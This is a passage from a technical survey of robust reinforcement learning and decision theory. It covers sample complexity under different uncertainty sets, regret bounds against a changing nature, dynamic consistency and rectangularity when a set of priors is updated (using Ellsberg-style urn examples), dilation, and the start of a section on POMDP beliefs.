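| None (ordinary learning) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | – |
| Total variation | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma},\dfrac1\sigma\Big\}$ | never more, and less if $\sigma>1-\gamma$ |
| Chi-square | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\dfrac{\max\{\sigma,\sqrt\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ | can be more once $\sigma>1-\gamma$ |
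| Relative entropy, $\sigma<1$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+m+\dfrac{\sqrt\sigma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ | can be more once $\sigma>1-\gamma$ |
| Relative entropy, $\sigma\ge\ln(1/p_{\min})$ | $\dfrac{SA}{p_{\min}}$ | less, unless $p_{\min}$ is tiny |

In the fourth row, $m$ is the smallest of $e^{\sigma/p_{\min}}$, $\sqrt\sigma/p_{\min}$ and $1/p_{\min}$.

The result for total variation is due to Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, who also proved that no method can do better. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, robust learning takes a tenth of the data that ordinary learning takes. One way to see why is to look at the gap $D$ between the highest and the lowest state value. In every period, nature can move a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the state with the lowest value, so

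$$D\le 1+\gamma(1-\sigma)D,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad D\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}$$

The gap between values is at most 9.2 in this example, while in an ordinary problem it can reach 100. When the values are closer together, an error in an estimated row has less effect. However, the agent is learning a policy for the worst case, and the same data may not be enough to find a good policy for the nominal model.

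A chi-square set can make learning harder because it magnifies errors in small probabilities. If a bad event has a nominal chance of 0.01 and $\sigma=1$, nature can raise the chance to 0.110. If the agent estimates the nominal chance as 0.005, it calculates a worst case of 0.076, so its error grows almost sevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.034. In a total variation set, nature adds the same amount to both probabilities, so the error stays at 0.005. Shi and colleagues prove that, at $\sigma=1$, learning with a chi-square set takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as ordinary learning.

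For relative entropy, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples do not yet match in all cases. With $\gamma=0.99$, $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the bounds of Wang, Bastian and colleagues imply that robust learning needs between 11 and 64 times as many samples as ordinary learning. The best earlier upper bound was 10,000 times as many. When the radius is very large, the problem becomes easy again because nature can make any possible transition certain. The agent then only has to find out which transitions are possible, which takes about $1/p_{\min}$ samples per state-action pair. This rate does not depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ or the discount factor.

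Discounting also affects the comparison. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study the long-run average reward with total variation sets of radius at most $\sigma$. They assume that under every stationary policy and every kernel in the set, the process settles into a single group of recurring states. Let $D_0$ be the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward, after subtracting the long-run average, under the optimal policy for the nominal model, and let $D_\sigma$ be its robust counterpart. Ordinary learning takes $SA\,D_0/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Robust learning takes

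$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\{D_0,D_\sigma\}+\sigma D_\sigma^2\Big)$$

if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\sigma D_0$, and no method can improve on this rate. For a larger $\varepsilon$ the second term disappears, because the uncertainty can then lower the best average reward by no more than the error the agent already tolerates.

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $D_0=D_\sigma=10$, robust learning takes twice as much data as ordinary learning. With $D_0=50$ and $D_\sigma=2$, it takes about a twentieth as much. If all rows have the same radius, the earlier argument with $\gamma=1$ gives $D_\sigma\le1/\sigma$, so the extra term is at most $D_\sigma$. The extra term can be much larger if the radius varies between rows, which the model of Yang and colleagues allows.

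### From a fixed dataset

An agent that has only a hospital's past treatment records cannot ask for more observations of a rare treatment. If the rarest state-action pair makes up a share $\mu$ of the record, the agent has to wait for the record to contain enough examples of that pair. For total variation sets, the simulator rate then becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\frac1\sigma\Big\}$$

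A balanced dataset has $\mu=1/(SA)$, which gives the same rate as the simulator. If there are 1,000 state-action pairs and the rarest appears once in 100,000 transitions, the agent needs a hundred times as much data as it would with a balanced dataset. Imbalance increases the data needed for ordinary learning in the same way, so the comparison between robust and ordinary learning does not change. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to datasets that cover every pair.

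The data need not cover every state-action pair, since the agent will never use most of the bad actions. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes only that the data cover the states and actions that the optimal robust policy visits. This must hold for visits under worst-case transitions as well as under the true kernel, which is all that ordinary learning requires. If a machine overheats only under unfavourable kernels, the log may contain no examples of overheating, yet the robust agent needs to know what to do when it happens. Robust learning therefore needs broader coverage, even where the rates suggest that it needs less data.

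Another result supports using a robust policy even if the environment will not change. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers methods that use $T$ observations to choose a policy and compute a lower bound on its value. With an uncertainty set of radius $\rho$, the bound fails, meaning it exceeds the policy's true value, with probability about $e^{-\rho T}$ for large $T$. Among all methods with the same failure rate, the robust one gives the highest bound. The failure probability of the L1 region with a fixed radius $\epsilon$ similarly falls like $e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$. This optimality depends on the set's shape, and an arbitrary confidence region will usually be more cautious than necessary.

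### Learning by acting in the training model

An agent may also have to collect its own data by acting, so its actions determine which states it can observe next. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, let the agent act in the nominal model over episodes of $H$ steps and judge its policies by their worst-case values. In each episode, the agent favours actions whose worst-case value could still be high given the data so far.

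For chi-square sets, their method needs on the order of $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\varepsilon^2$ steps, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. The best ordinary methods need about $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$, so robustness increases the number of steps by a factor of about $H(1+\sigma)$. The lower bound cannot hold for very small radii, because the problem becomes the ordinary one when the radius is zero.

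For relative entropy, the upper bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for episodes of ten steps, while the lower bound has no such factor. This makes the guarantee useless in practice except for very short episodes, although Ghosh and colleagues call the method near-optimal apart from its dependence on $H$.

Total variation sets need the fewest samples when a simulator is available, but they cause the most trouble when the agent must learn by acting. They let nature move probability to states that the nominal model never or rarely reaches. A simulator can start in such a state, but an agent that has to get there by acting may never see it, and then cannot learn what to do if a changed environment leads there. Earlier papers avoided the problem by making extra assumptions, such as that all the worst transitions lead to a known failure state. Chi-square and relative-entropy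 sets avoid it without such assumptions, because nature cannot give positive probability to a transition that the nominal model rules out.

### Learning against nature itself

In all these cases the data come from one fixed kernel. An agent that learns in the real system may face a nature that keeps changing the transition probabilities, and the agent sees the next state but not those probabilities. If it also does not know the uncertainty set, exploring first and then exploiting fails, although this works against a fixed kernel. Nature can behave one way while the agent explores and another way afterwards.

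Performance is measured by regret against the maximin value. Let $V^\star$ be the maximin value of an episode for the true uncertainty set, and let $V^{\pi_k,\nu_k}$ be the expected return of the agent's policy $\pi_k$ against nature's choices $\nu_k$ in episode $k$. After $K$ episodes, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^\star-V^{\pi_k,\nu_k}\big)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the agent's average return ends up at least as high as the return it could have guaranteed had it known the uncertainty set from the start. Regret can be negative, because nature need not choose the worst model in the set.

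A more ambitious benchmark would be the fixed policy that would have earned the most against nature's actual choices. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that learning to match this benchmark can take impractically many episodes. In the paper's example, the agent makes $H$ choices between two actions, and only one rule for making them leads to the reward at the end. Nature relabels the states at random in every episode, so the agent cannot tell whether it is still on the right path. It has to search through $2^H$ possible rules, and for $H=20$ its regret grows in proportion to $K$ for about a million episodes.

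Against the maximin value, Tian and colleagues obtained the first regret bound that grows more slowly than $K$. For $K\ge H^3SA$, with $S$ states at each step and rewards of at most 1 per step, it is

$$\tilde O\big(H^2S^{1/3}A^{1/3}K^{2/3}+H^2S\big)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The algorithm is efficient. It keeps one value estimate for each state and step, together with a score for each action, and it gives more weight to recent episodes. The bound does not depend on how many choices nature has.

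Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved the growth to a square root:

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AK}\big)$$

They assume that nature can always keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode to 1 or less. On that scale, the bound of Tian and colleagues shrinks by a factor of $H$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the newer bound is then smaller only when $K$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes with ten states and five actions. But the newer bound grows much more slowly over long runs. Over a million episodes, it grows by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

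The method forecasts the outcome of each policy with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis about the uncertainty set has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it is incompatible with the hypothesis. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts stayed incompatible with a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit steadily and eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The forecasts therefore have to become compatible with that hypothesis. An extra bettor profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic.

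Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the regret bound applies to each true one. If the wind never reaches half the strength the modeller feared, and the hypotheses include a smaller uncertainty set that reflects this, the agent's average return approaches that set's higher maximin value. Learning can therefore make the agent less cautious than a set fixed in advance would.

Appel and Kosoy present their result as an improvement on that of Tian and colleagues, but the two results assume different orders of play. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, point out that nature sees the agent's action in Appel and Kosoy's model, which lowers the benchmark for regret. In the earlier example of a hidden switch that nature can reset on every visit, the maximin value is 2.37 if nature does not see the action but 0 if it does,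 so an agent that earns nothing has no regret under Appel and Kosoy's benchmark. The two values are equal for sa-rectangular sets, so the objection matters only when nature's choices for different actions are linked.

Liu and colleagues prove a square-root bound for the harder benchmark:

$$\tilde O\big(H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}\big)$$

Here $S$ counts the states of all steps together. If $S$ instead counts the states at each step, and rewards are at most 1 per step, the bound becomes $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. On the same scale, Appel and Kosoy's bound is $H^2S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$, so the newer bound is smaller when each step has more than $H$ states. However, Liu and colleagues restrict nature in another way by making it fix its choices for all states at the start of each episode, while Appel and Kosoy let it react to what happens during the episode.

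They also explain why methods that learn separate values for each step tend not to improve on the two-thirds power. Suppose a second-step state causes no losses for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average loss recorded there never rises above 0.01. Over those last episodes, the loss estimates used at the first step therefore add up to only about 50, when the true total is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the agent remembers $W$ episodes, the lag adds about $W$ to the total error and the noise adds about $K/\sqrt W$. The best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$, which makes both terms of order $K^{2/3}$.

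The new algorithm avoids the compromise by keeping a large collection of complete value tables and judging each by whole episodes. This takes far too much computation, because even with five steps, 20 states in total and 1,000 episodes, there can be about $10^{74}$ tables. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient either, and no known efficient algorithm achieves square-root regret against every possible nature.

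An agent's regret can grow more slowly than $K^{2/3}$ if nature rarely changes its behaviour. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) gives a version of the step-by-step method whose regret grows like $\sqrt{LK}$ if nature switches $L$ times, and never faster than $K^{2/3}$. The agent does not need to know $L$. With ten switches in a million episodes, $\sqrt{LK}$ is about 3,200, while $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The benchmark is also stricter, because it is the maximin value over only the choices nature made. If nature never changes its choice, the agent has to match the best policy for the kernel it faces.

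## Updating a set of models on an observation

A robust agent often learns something before it has finished acting. With a single model, it would condition that model on the observation by Bayes' rule. With a set of models, the obvious extension is prior-by-prior updating, which conditions every model in the set and keeps all the results. If the agent then recomputes the worst case over the updated set, it sometimes prefers an action that it had decided against in advance, even though it had planned for that observation. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that the plan judged best in advance is still judged best after each observation.

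### A plan that the agent abandons

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the colour is right. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) analyses a game of this kind, which adds an announcement to another of Ellsberg's urns.

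Let $b$ be the chance of drawing a black ball, which lies between 0 and 2/3. The chance of yellow is then $2/3-b$.

| Chance of winning | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 2/3 for every $b$ | $1-b$, at least 1/3 |
| After "not yellow" | $\dfrac{b}{1/3+b}$, at least 0 | $\dfrac{1/3}{1/3+b}$, at least 1/3 |

In advance, the agent plans to bet on black, because it would then win on either black or yellow, and there are 60 of those balls whatever the mix. When it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each prior separately, the lowest probability of winning is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so it switches to red.

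The original plan was a hedge because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, which also win. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it still considers urns with few black balls but no longer counts their yellow balls in the plan's favor. An agent that always switches wins with probability $1-b$, which can be as low as 1/3. Over 900 rounds with the same urn, the original plan would win about 600 times whatever the mix, while switching would win only about 300 times if the urn had no yellow balls.

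The reversal also occurs with less extreme urns. Epstein and Schneider let the unknown chance vary only between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the announcement, black guarantees 2/3 and red 1/2, but afterward black guarantees 1/3 and red 2/5.

The same problem arises in the earlier game with one urn and two tries, where a red ball wins on the first try, a black ball wins on the second, and the share of red balls $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose that after a failed first try the agent may stop and take a sure 0.2. Before the first try, the plan to play on guarantees an expected payoff of 0.75. The plan to stop after a failure has an expected payoff of $p+0.2(1-p)$, which can be as low as 0.28. But after a failure, the worst-case chance of winning on the second try is only 0.1, so the agent takes the 0.2 and abandons the plan with the higher guarantee.

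### Rectangular sets of histories

Epstein and Schneider define rectangularity for sets of probability measures over whole histories, without mentioning states, actions or kernels. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be such a set, and suppose that the agent is about to learn which of several events $E$ has occurred. A measure in $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a one-step forecast, which gives the chance of each $E$, and a conditional forecast of everything that follows each $E$. The set is rectangular if the agent can take the one-step forecast from one measure and the conditional forecasts from any others, and the result is still in the set:

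$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_E m(E)\,q_E(\,\cdot\mid E):\ m\in\mathcal{Q},\ q_E\in\mathcal{Q}\ \text{for each }E\Big\}$$

The updated set after every later observation must have the same property. Every measure in $\mathcal{Q}$ belongs to the set on the right, because all the parts can come from that same measure. The condition therefore only requires $\mathcal{Q}$ to contain the mixed combinations.

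A product over states is a special case of Epstein and Schneider's definition. If the agent's policy is fixed and nature picks transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$ each time the agent is in state $s$, then the possible one-step forecasts after any history are those that the current state's set allows. Nature's choice now does not restrict its later ones, so any of these forecasts can be combined with any possible continuation. The agent has to observe the state for this to work, because the set after a history may depend only on what the agent has seen. Epstein and Schneider also let the set depend on the entire history, so the range of forecasts can, for instance, widen after a surprise.

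A static nature must use the same probabilities whenever a state recurs, so its measures over histories usually form a smaller set that is not rectangular in this sense. For finite horizons, Grand-Clément gives each period its own copy of the states, so no state recurs, but different histories may still lead to the same state. For convex rectangular sets of kernels, the maximin value is the same whether nature is static or dynamic.

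The easiest way to build a rectangular set is to start from the one-step forecasts. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a number goes up or down by 1 each period, and the agent thinks the chance of a rise is in an interval such as 0.4 to 0.6. If the agent allows the whole interval after every history, exactly one rectangular set has these one-step forecasts. It contains every measure whose one-step forecasts all lie in the interval, including measures under which the chance of a rise keeps changing. An agent that is sure the chance is constant has a smaller, coupled set.

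### The rectangular hull of the urn

In the three-colour urn, let $m$ be the chance of "not yellow" and $c$ the chance that a ball is red, given that it is not yellow. Each can be anything from 1/3 to 1. The chance of red is $mc$, and in the original set it is always 1/3, so a high $m$ goes with a low $c$. The rectangular hull drops this link and allows every pair:

$$\mathrm{Rec}(\mathcal{Q})=\{(m,c):\ \tfrac13\le m\le1,\ \tfrac13\le c\le1\}$$

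In the hull, the chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. A plan to bet on black wins with chance $1-mc$, which falls to 0 when every ball is red. A plan to bet on red wins with chance $1-m(1-c)$, which is at least 1/3. An agent that uses the hull therefore plans to bet on red from the start, and the announcement gives it no reason to change its plan.

This consistency comes from including urns that the agent knows are impossible. The agent has been told that 30 of the 90 balls are red, yet its worst case for black is an urn with 90 red balls. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the drawback that the hull reverses the sensible ranking in advance, and they take the example to show that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic. In the game with two tries, the hull similarly makes the agent plan to stop after a failure, because playing on guarantees only 0.19 when nature may use a second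 urn.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will be told and when. If the agent were told whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of "not red" is known to be 2/3 and the chance of black given "not red" can be anything from 0 to 1. Taking the hull would add no models. The same knowledge about the urn can thus lead to a reversal under one announcement and not under another, and an agent that uses the hull to avoid reversals needs a different hull for each schedule of announcements.

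### What dynamic consistency requires

Epstein and Schneider's theorem concerns an agent that ranks plans at every point in a tree of possible observations. It has five premises:

1. After each observation, the ranking depends only on what the agent has learned and on what the plans pay from then on in the outcomes that remain possible.
2. At each point, the ranking satisfies the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms, so the agent judges plans by their worst case over some set of distributions.
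3. The agent's ranking of payments with known odds does not depend on the state or shift with the passage of time.
4. If two plans pay the same now, and one is at least as good after every possible next observation, then it is at least as good now. If it is strictly better after an observation that the agent takes seriously, it is strictly better now.
5. The agent takes every event in the tree seriously in advance.

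The rankings satisfy all five exactly when there are a discount factor $\beta>0$, a utility function $u$, and a closed, convex, rectangular set $\mathcal{Q}$ of measures that give every event positive probability, such that the value of a plan $h$ at time $t$ is

$$V_t(h)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_t}\ \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{\tau\ge t}\beta^{\tau-t}u(h_\tau)\Big]$$

Here $h_\tau$ is what the plan pays at time $\tau$, and $\mathcal{Q}_t$ comes from $\mathcal{Q}$ by prior-by-prior updating on everything observed up to time $t$. The agent's preferences determine $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\beta$ uniquely. Rectangularity then gives the recursion

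$$V_t(h)=u(h_t)+\beta\,\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big[V_{t+1}(h)\big]$$

where $m$ ranges over the one-step forecasts. When those forecasts depend only on an observed state, this has the same form as nature's equation for a fixed policy in a robust decision process.

The link between the fourth premise and rectangularity is easiest to see when all payments come at the end, in units of utility. Let $V_E(f)$ be the value of a plan $f$ after the agent observes $E$. Replace what remains of the plan after each $E$ by a sure payment of $V_E(f)$. The agent is indifferent to the replacement after every observation, so by the fourth premise it is indifferent in advance. Hence

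$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_q[f]\ =\ \min_{m}\ \sum_E m(E)\,V_E(f)\quad\text{for every }f$$

Since $V_E(f)$ is a worst case, the right-hand side is the worst case over all combinations of a one-step forecast with conditional forecasts. These combinations form a closed, convex set. Two such sets with the same worst case for every plan must be identical, so $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all the combinations. Conversely, if $\mathcal{Q}$ is rectangular, its worst case equals the right-hand side, so a plan that is better than another after every observation is also better in advance.

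An agent that has a single prior and maximises expected utility at every point is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider present their theorem as the counterpart for sets of priors. Unlike the single-prior theorem, which allows any prior, theirs excludes the natural set of priors for the three-colour urn.

As long as the first premise holds, no other updating rule can make that description correct. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show this by comparing two versions of the game. In the first, yellow pays 1 and the agent plans to bet on black. In the second, yellow pays nothing, so before the observation a bet on red guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees 0, and the agent plans to bet on red. After "not yellow", the two games are identical, so by the first premise the agent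 must make the same bet in both and abandon its plan in one of them.

With prior-by-prior updating, the agent bets on red in both games, which breaks its plan for the game in which yellow pays 1. Another proposal is to keep only the models under which the observation was most likely. For this urn, that rule agrees with Dempster's rule, one of the alternatives that *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares with prior-by-prior updating. "Not yellow" is most likely when the urn has no yellow balls, so the agent concludes that black has a chance of 2/3 and bets on black in both games. It then follows its plan for the game in which yellow pays 1 but breaks its plan for the other game.

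### Dilation

In the urn, hearing "yellow" settles the matter and only "not yellow" makes the agent less sure of its bet. Sometimes the forecast widens whatever the agent observes, which statisticians call dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown chance $p$ between 0 and 1. The chance that the two match is

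$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

for every $p$. If the first coin lands heads, the chance of a match becomes $p$, and if it lands tails, it becomes $1-p$. In both cases an exact forecast of one half turns into the interval from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the coins match. Before the first toss it prefers the bet, which is worth 0.5. After seeing the toss, it takes the 0.4 because the bet's worst-case value is now 0. It knows in advance that it will do this whichever side comes up, so it would pay up to 0.1 to place its bet without seeing the first coin. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never has such a reason to avoid free information.

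Dilation is hard to avoid. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) proves that any event with an imprecise probability gives rise to it once coins with known odds, independent of everything else, are available. For example, suppose an event has a chance between 0.3 and 0.6, and a fair coin is tossed. The compound event that the coin lands heads and the event occurs, or the coin lands tails and it does not, has a chance of exactly one half. After heads, that chance becomes 0.3 to 0.6, and after tails, 0.4 to 0.7. If the original interval does not contain one half, a second coin with a suitable bias can shift it so that it does.

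They also find that a set's immunity to dilation depends on its shape, not its size. Among sets centred on the uniform distribution over an interval, the only immune ones are those that limit the ratio between the highest and lowest density. Unless such a set contains only one distribution, no event is like a fair coin toss, with the same probability under every distribution in the set. A set that limits the total variation distance from the uniform distribution, a common choice in robust learning, is not immune.

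When data have an informative likelihood, dilation is less of a problem than these constructions suggest. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads has probability 0.1 of lying in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, and then sees one toss. By Wasserman and Seidenfeld's criterion, the toss dilates the probabilities of only the two middle tenths. With a finer division, the affected share of the range shrinks. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advised robust statisticians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it. They mention an expert system in which dilation appeared and whose analysts suggested not gathering the information that led to it.

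In a published comment on their paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty instead of creating it. The agent always knew little about how the two coins would fall together, and the exact forecast for a match hid this. This describes the example well, because a bet on a match is a bet on the second coin with the side chosen by a fair toss. The toss hedges against the unknown bias, and seeing its result removes the hedge. But the explanation does not settle whether the agent should keep the bet. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study update rules that can make the forecasts narrower instead.

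Prior-by-prior updating can also fail to narrow a forecast when it should. In the urn with an unknown share $p$ of red balls, each model gives red its own fixed probability $p$ on the next draw, whatever the earlier draws were. An agent that starts with the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 still has that interval after 1,000 draws of which 300 were red. Critics call this belief inertia. To learn from the draws, the agent has to discard models under which they were very unlikely, as a confidence region does, but prior-by-prior updating discards a model only if it gave the observation zero probability.

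### Whether reversals count against maximin

Some economists conclude that the worst-case criterion itself is at fault. To test the claim that it is rational to prefer known odds, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) follow an agent with that preference through a sequence of decisions in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. Their examples also apply to the urn in which yellow pays 1.

An agent that does not foresee its own reversal can choose an option that is worse in every case. Suppose it can commit to red now for free, or pay 0.05 to choose a colour after the announcement. It pays because it plans to bet on black, which guarantees 0.62 after the fee, while red guarantees only 0.33. But after hearing "not yellow" it switches to red. Whatever ball was drawn, it ends up with 0.05 less than if it had committed to red.

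An agent that foresees the reversal avoids this loss, but it would give up as much as 1/3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Without the announcement, it bets on black, which guarantees 2/3. With the announcement, it knows that it will switch, which guarantees only 1/3.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that if the agent forces itself to follow its plan, its choices depend on sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays 1 only if the agent has first paid a fee $S$. If $S$ is below 1/3, the agent pays the fee and plans to bet on black. If $S$ is higher, it doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. After observing "not yellow", the agent can't recover any fee it paid and faces the same bets in both cases, yet it bets on black if it paid and on red if it did not.

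They suggest that people prefer known odds out of habit. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may know more or be able to influence the odds, so caution is sensible, and people carry that caution over to urns that nobody controls. On this view, assuming a hostile nature, as the worst-case criterion does, is appropriate only when there is a real opponent, and game theory already covers that case.

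Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that these implications look unreasonable only in isolation, and result from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The comparison of the two games supports him on the logic, since no agent can hold the advance preferences, follow its plans, and ignore payoffs in outcomes that did not happen in every game. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give up the advance preferences, and others in the dispute each give up something else.

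Any program that replans from a coupled set with prior-by-prior updating incurs the loss of 0.05. This loss matters even to an engineer who uses maximin to obtain a guarantee and does not care about the dispute over rational preferences. The criticism therefore applies to how the program replans, even if it does not weaken the guarantee for the original policy.

### Restricting the set

Epstein and Schneider keep dynamic consistency and require the agent to evaluate plans with rectangular sets. They distinguish the laws the agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions. For example, the possible laws may be those within some total relative entropy of a reference model, which form a coupled set. The agent can still compute the one-step forecasts these laws allow and build the rectangular hull from them. Epstein and Schneider know of no intuitive choice that the hull contradicts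 in this case, but they admit they cannot prove there is none.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, interpret the same enlargement as consulting a panel of experts, with each measure being one expert's opinion. The decision maker adds imaginary experts, who combine the forecasts of real ones, until the set is rectangular. They derive this procedure from two coherence axioms and recommend it as a way to avoid sure regret. In the urn example, however, one of the added experts believes every ball is red, which the decision maker knows is false.

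Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the restriction excludes ordinary situations, such as hearing the announcement "not yellow", in which a theory of rational choice should prescribe what to do. The objection is strong when several observations depend on a single fixed quantity. It is weaker when one-step forecasts are the natural starting point, as with the number that rises or falls by 1, or when the environment can change between periods.

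The difficulty also arises in the smooth ambiguity model, which replaces the minimum with an average over models that gives extra weight to bad results. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that only if a condition similar to rectangularity holds can this criterion both be dynamically consistent and ignore outcomes that the observation has ruled out.

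### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and the original plan but give up the first premise. The agent updates only some of its models, chosen according to the plan and the other options it had. It starts from the models under which the plan is at least as good as every feasible alternative with the same payoffs in the outcomes the observation excluded. It must keep the update of at least one of these, $r$, and may add the update of any other model under which the rest of the plan is worth at least as much as under $r$. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this procedure generates every dynamically consistent rule that applies Bayes' rule to some of the models.

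When yellow pays 1 and the plan is to bet on black, the supporting models are those with at least as many black balls as red ones. After "not yellow", black's probability ranges from 1/2 to 2/3 in the largest set the agent can keep. A bet on black then has at least a 1/2 chance of winning, while a bet on red is guaranteed only 1/3, so the agent follows its plan. When yellow pays nothing and the plan is to bet on red, red's probability ranges from 1/2 to 1 in the largest set. The agent learns the same fact about the same urn in both games but ends up with different sets.

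Both sets contain the model in which red and black are equally likely, but the agent cannot in general use that model in both games. Suppose that after "not yellow" the agent can also choose a sure payment of 0.6. The advance plans stay the same. But to prefer black to the sure payment in the first game, the agent must now believe that black has a chance of at least 0.6, and to prefer red in the second game, it must believe the same of red. No model satisfies both conditions, so the update has to depend on the game.

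The rule keeps the chosen plan at least as good as the alternatives, but it cannot always preserve the plan's advantage over them. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, black has a known chance of 1/3, red has a chance between 1/4 and 5/12, and yellow always pays 1. The agent can divide a total payment of 3 between black and red, with at most 2 on red. Its best plan in advance is to put 2 on black and 1 on red. After learning that the colour is not yellow, the agent judges every division that favours black by the lowest chance of black in its updated set. If that chance is below one half, an even split looks better than the plan, and if it is above one half, putting all 3 on black looks better. If it is exactly one half, the plan is still optimal but ties with both alternatives, although it was strictly better in advance. No update rule that produces a set of models can preserve the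 plan's strict advantage in this example.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call such updating a distortion of beliefs. They object that the agent discards models without evidence against them, because keeping them could change its plan. Since the agent needs the plan before it can update, updating gives it no guidance beyond sticking to the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff reply that a preference for hedging links what an agent wants in one outcome to what it would have received in another, so later choices must be consistent with that link. Consistent updating also ensures that free information never has negative value. Their *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other criteria, including the smooth model and the entropy penalty of Hansen and Sargent.

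An agent can also keep its advance plan without updating any set. The robust problem in the earlier sections already works this way, since its solution is one policy for all histories and the worst-case guarantee applies to that policy as a whole. With the three-colour urn, the policy "bet on black" wins at least two thirds of the time over many draws. This guarantee doesn't cover the non-yellow draws on their own, so an agent that needs a guarantee for those draws has a reason to choose red. The infra-Bayesian update is a formal way to follow the advance plan step by step, by tracking the rewards the agent would have received under the excluded outcomes.

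Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out a practical drawback of the advance plan. An agent with a coupled set may have to compare complete plans before it starts, including branches it will never reach, whereas a Bayesian can wait for an observation, update, and work out only the branch that has occurred. With 20 yes-or-no observations, a complete plan has more than a million final branches.

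## Hidden states and the changing meaning of past observations

In the decision processes considered so far, the agent always knows its current state. But a doctor sees test results, not the disease, and a robot often has only an estimate of its position. Such an agent has to infer the state from past observations, using the same probabilities that nature may choose. A single choice by nature then affects how the agent should interpret several observations, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

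### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a finite set of observations to the ordinary model. On reaching state $s'$, the agent receives observation $z$ with probability $O(s',z)$. It sees its observations and its own actions but not the states. Its belief $b$ is the probability distribution over states given everything it has seen. If it takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

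$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',z)\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}O(s'',z)\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s'')}$$

The numerator is the probability of reaching $s'$ and observing $z$, and the denominator is the total probability of observing $z$.

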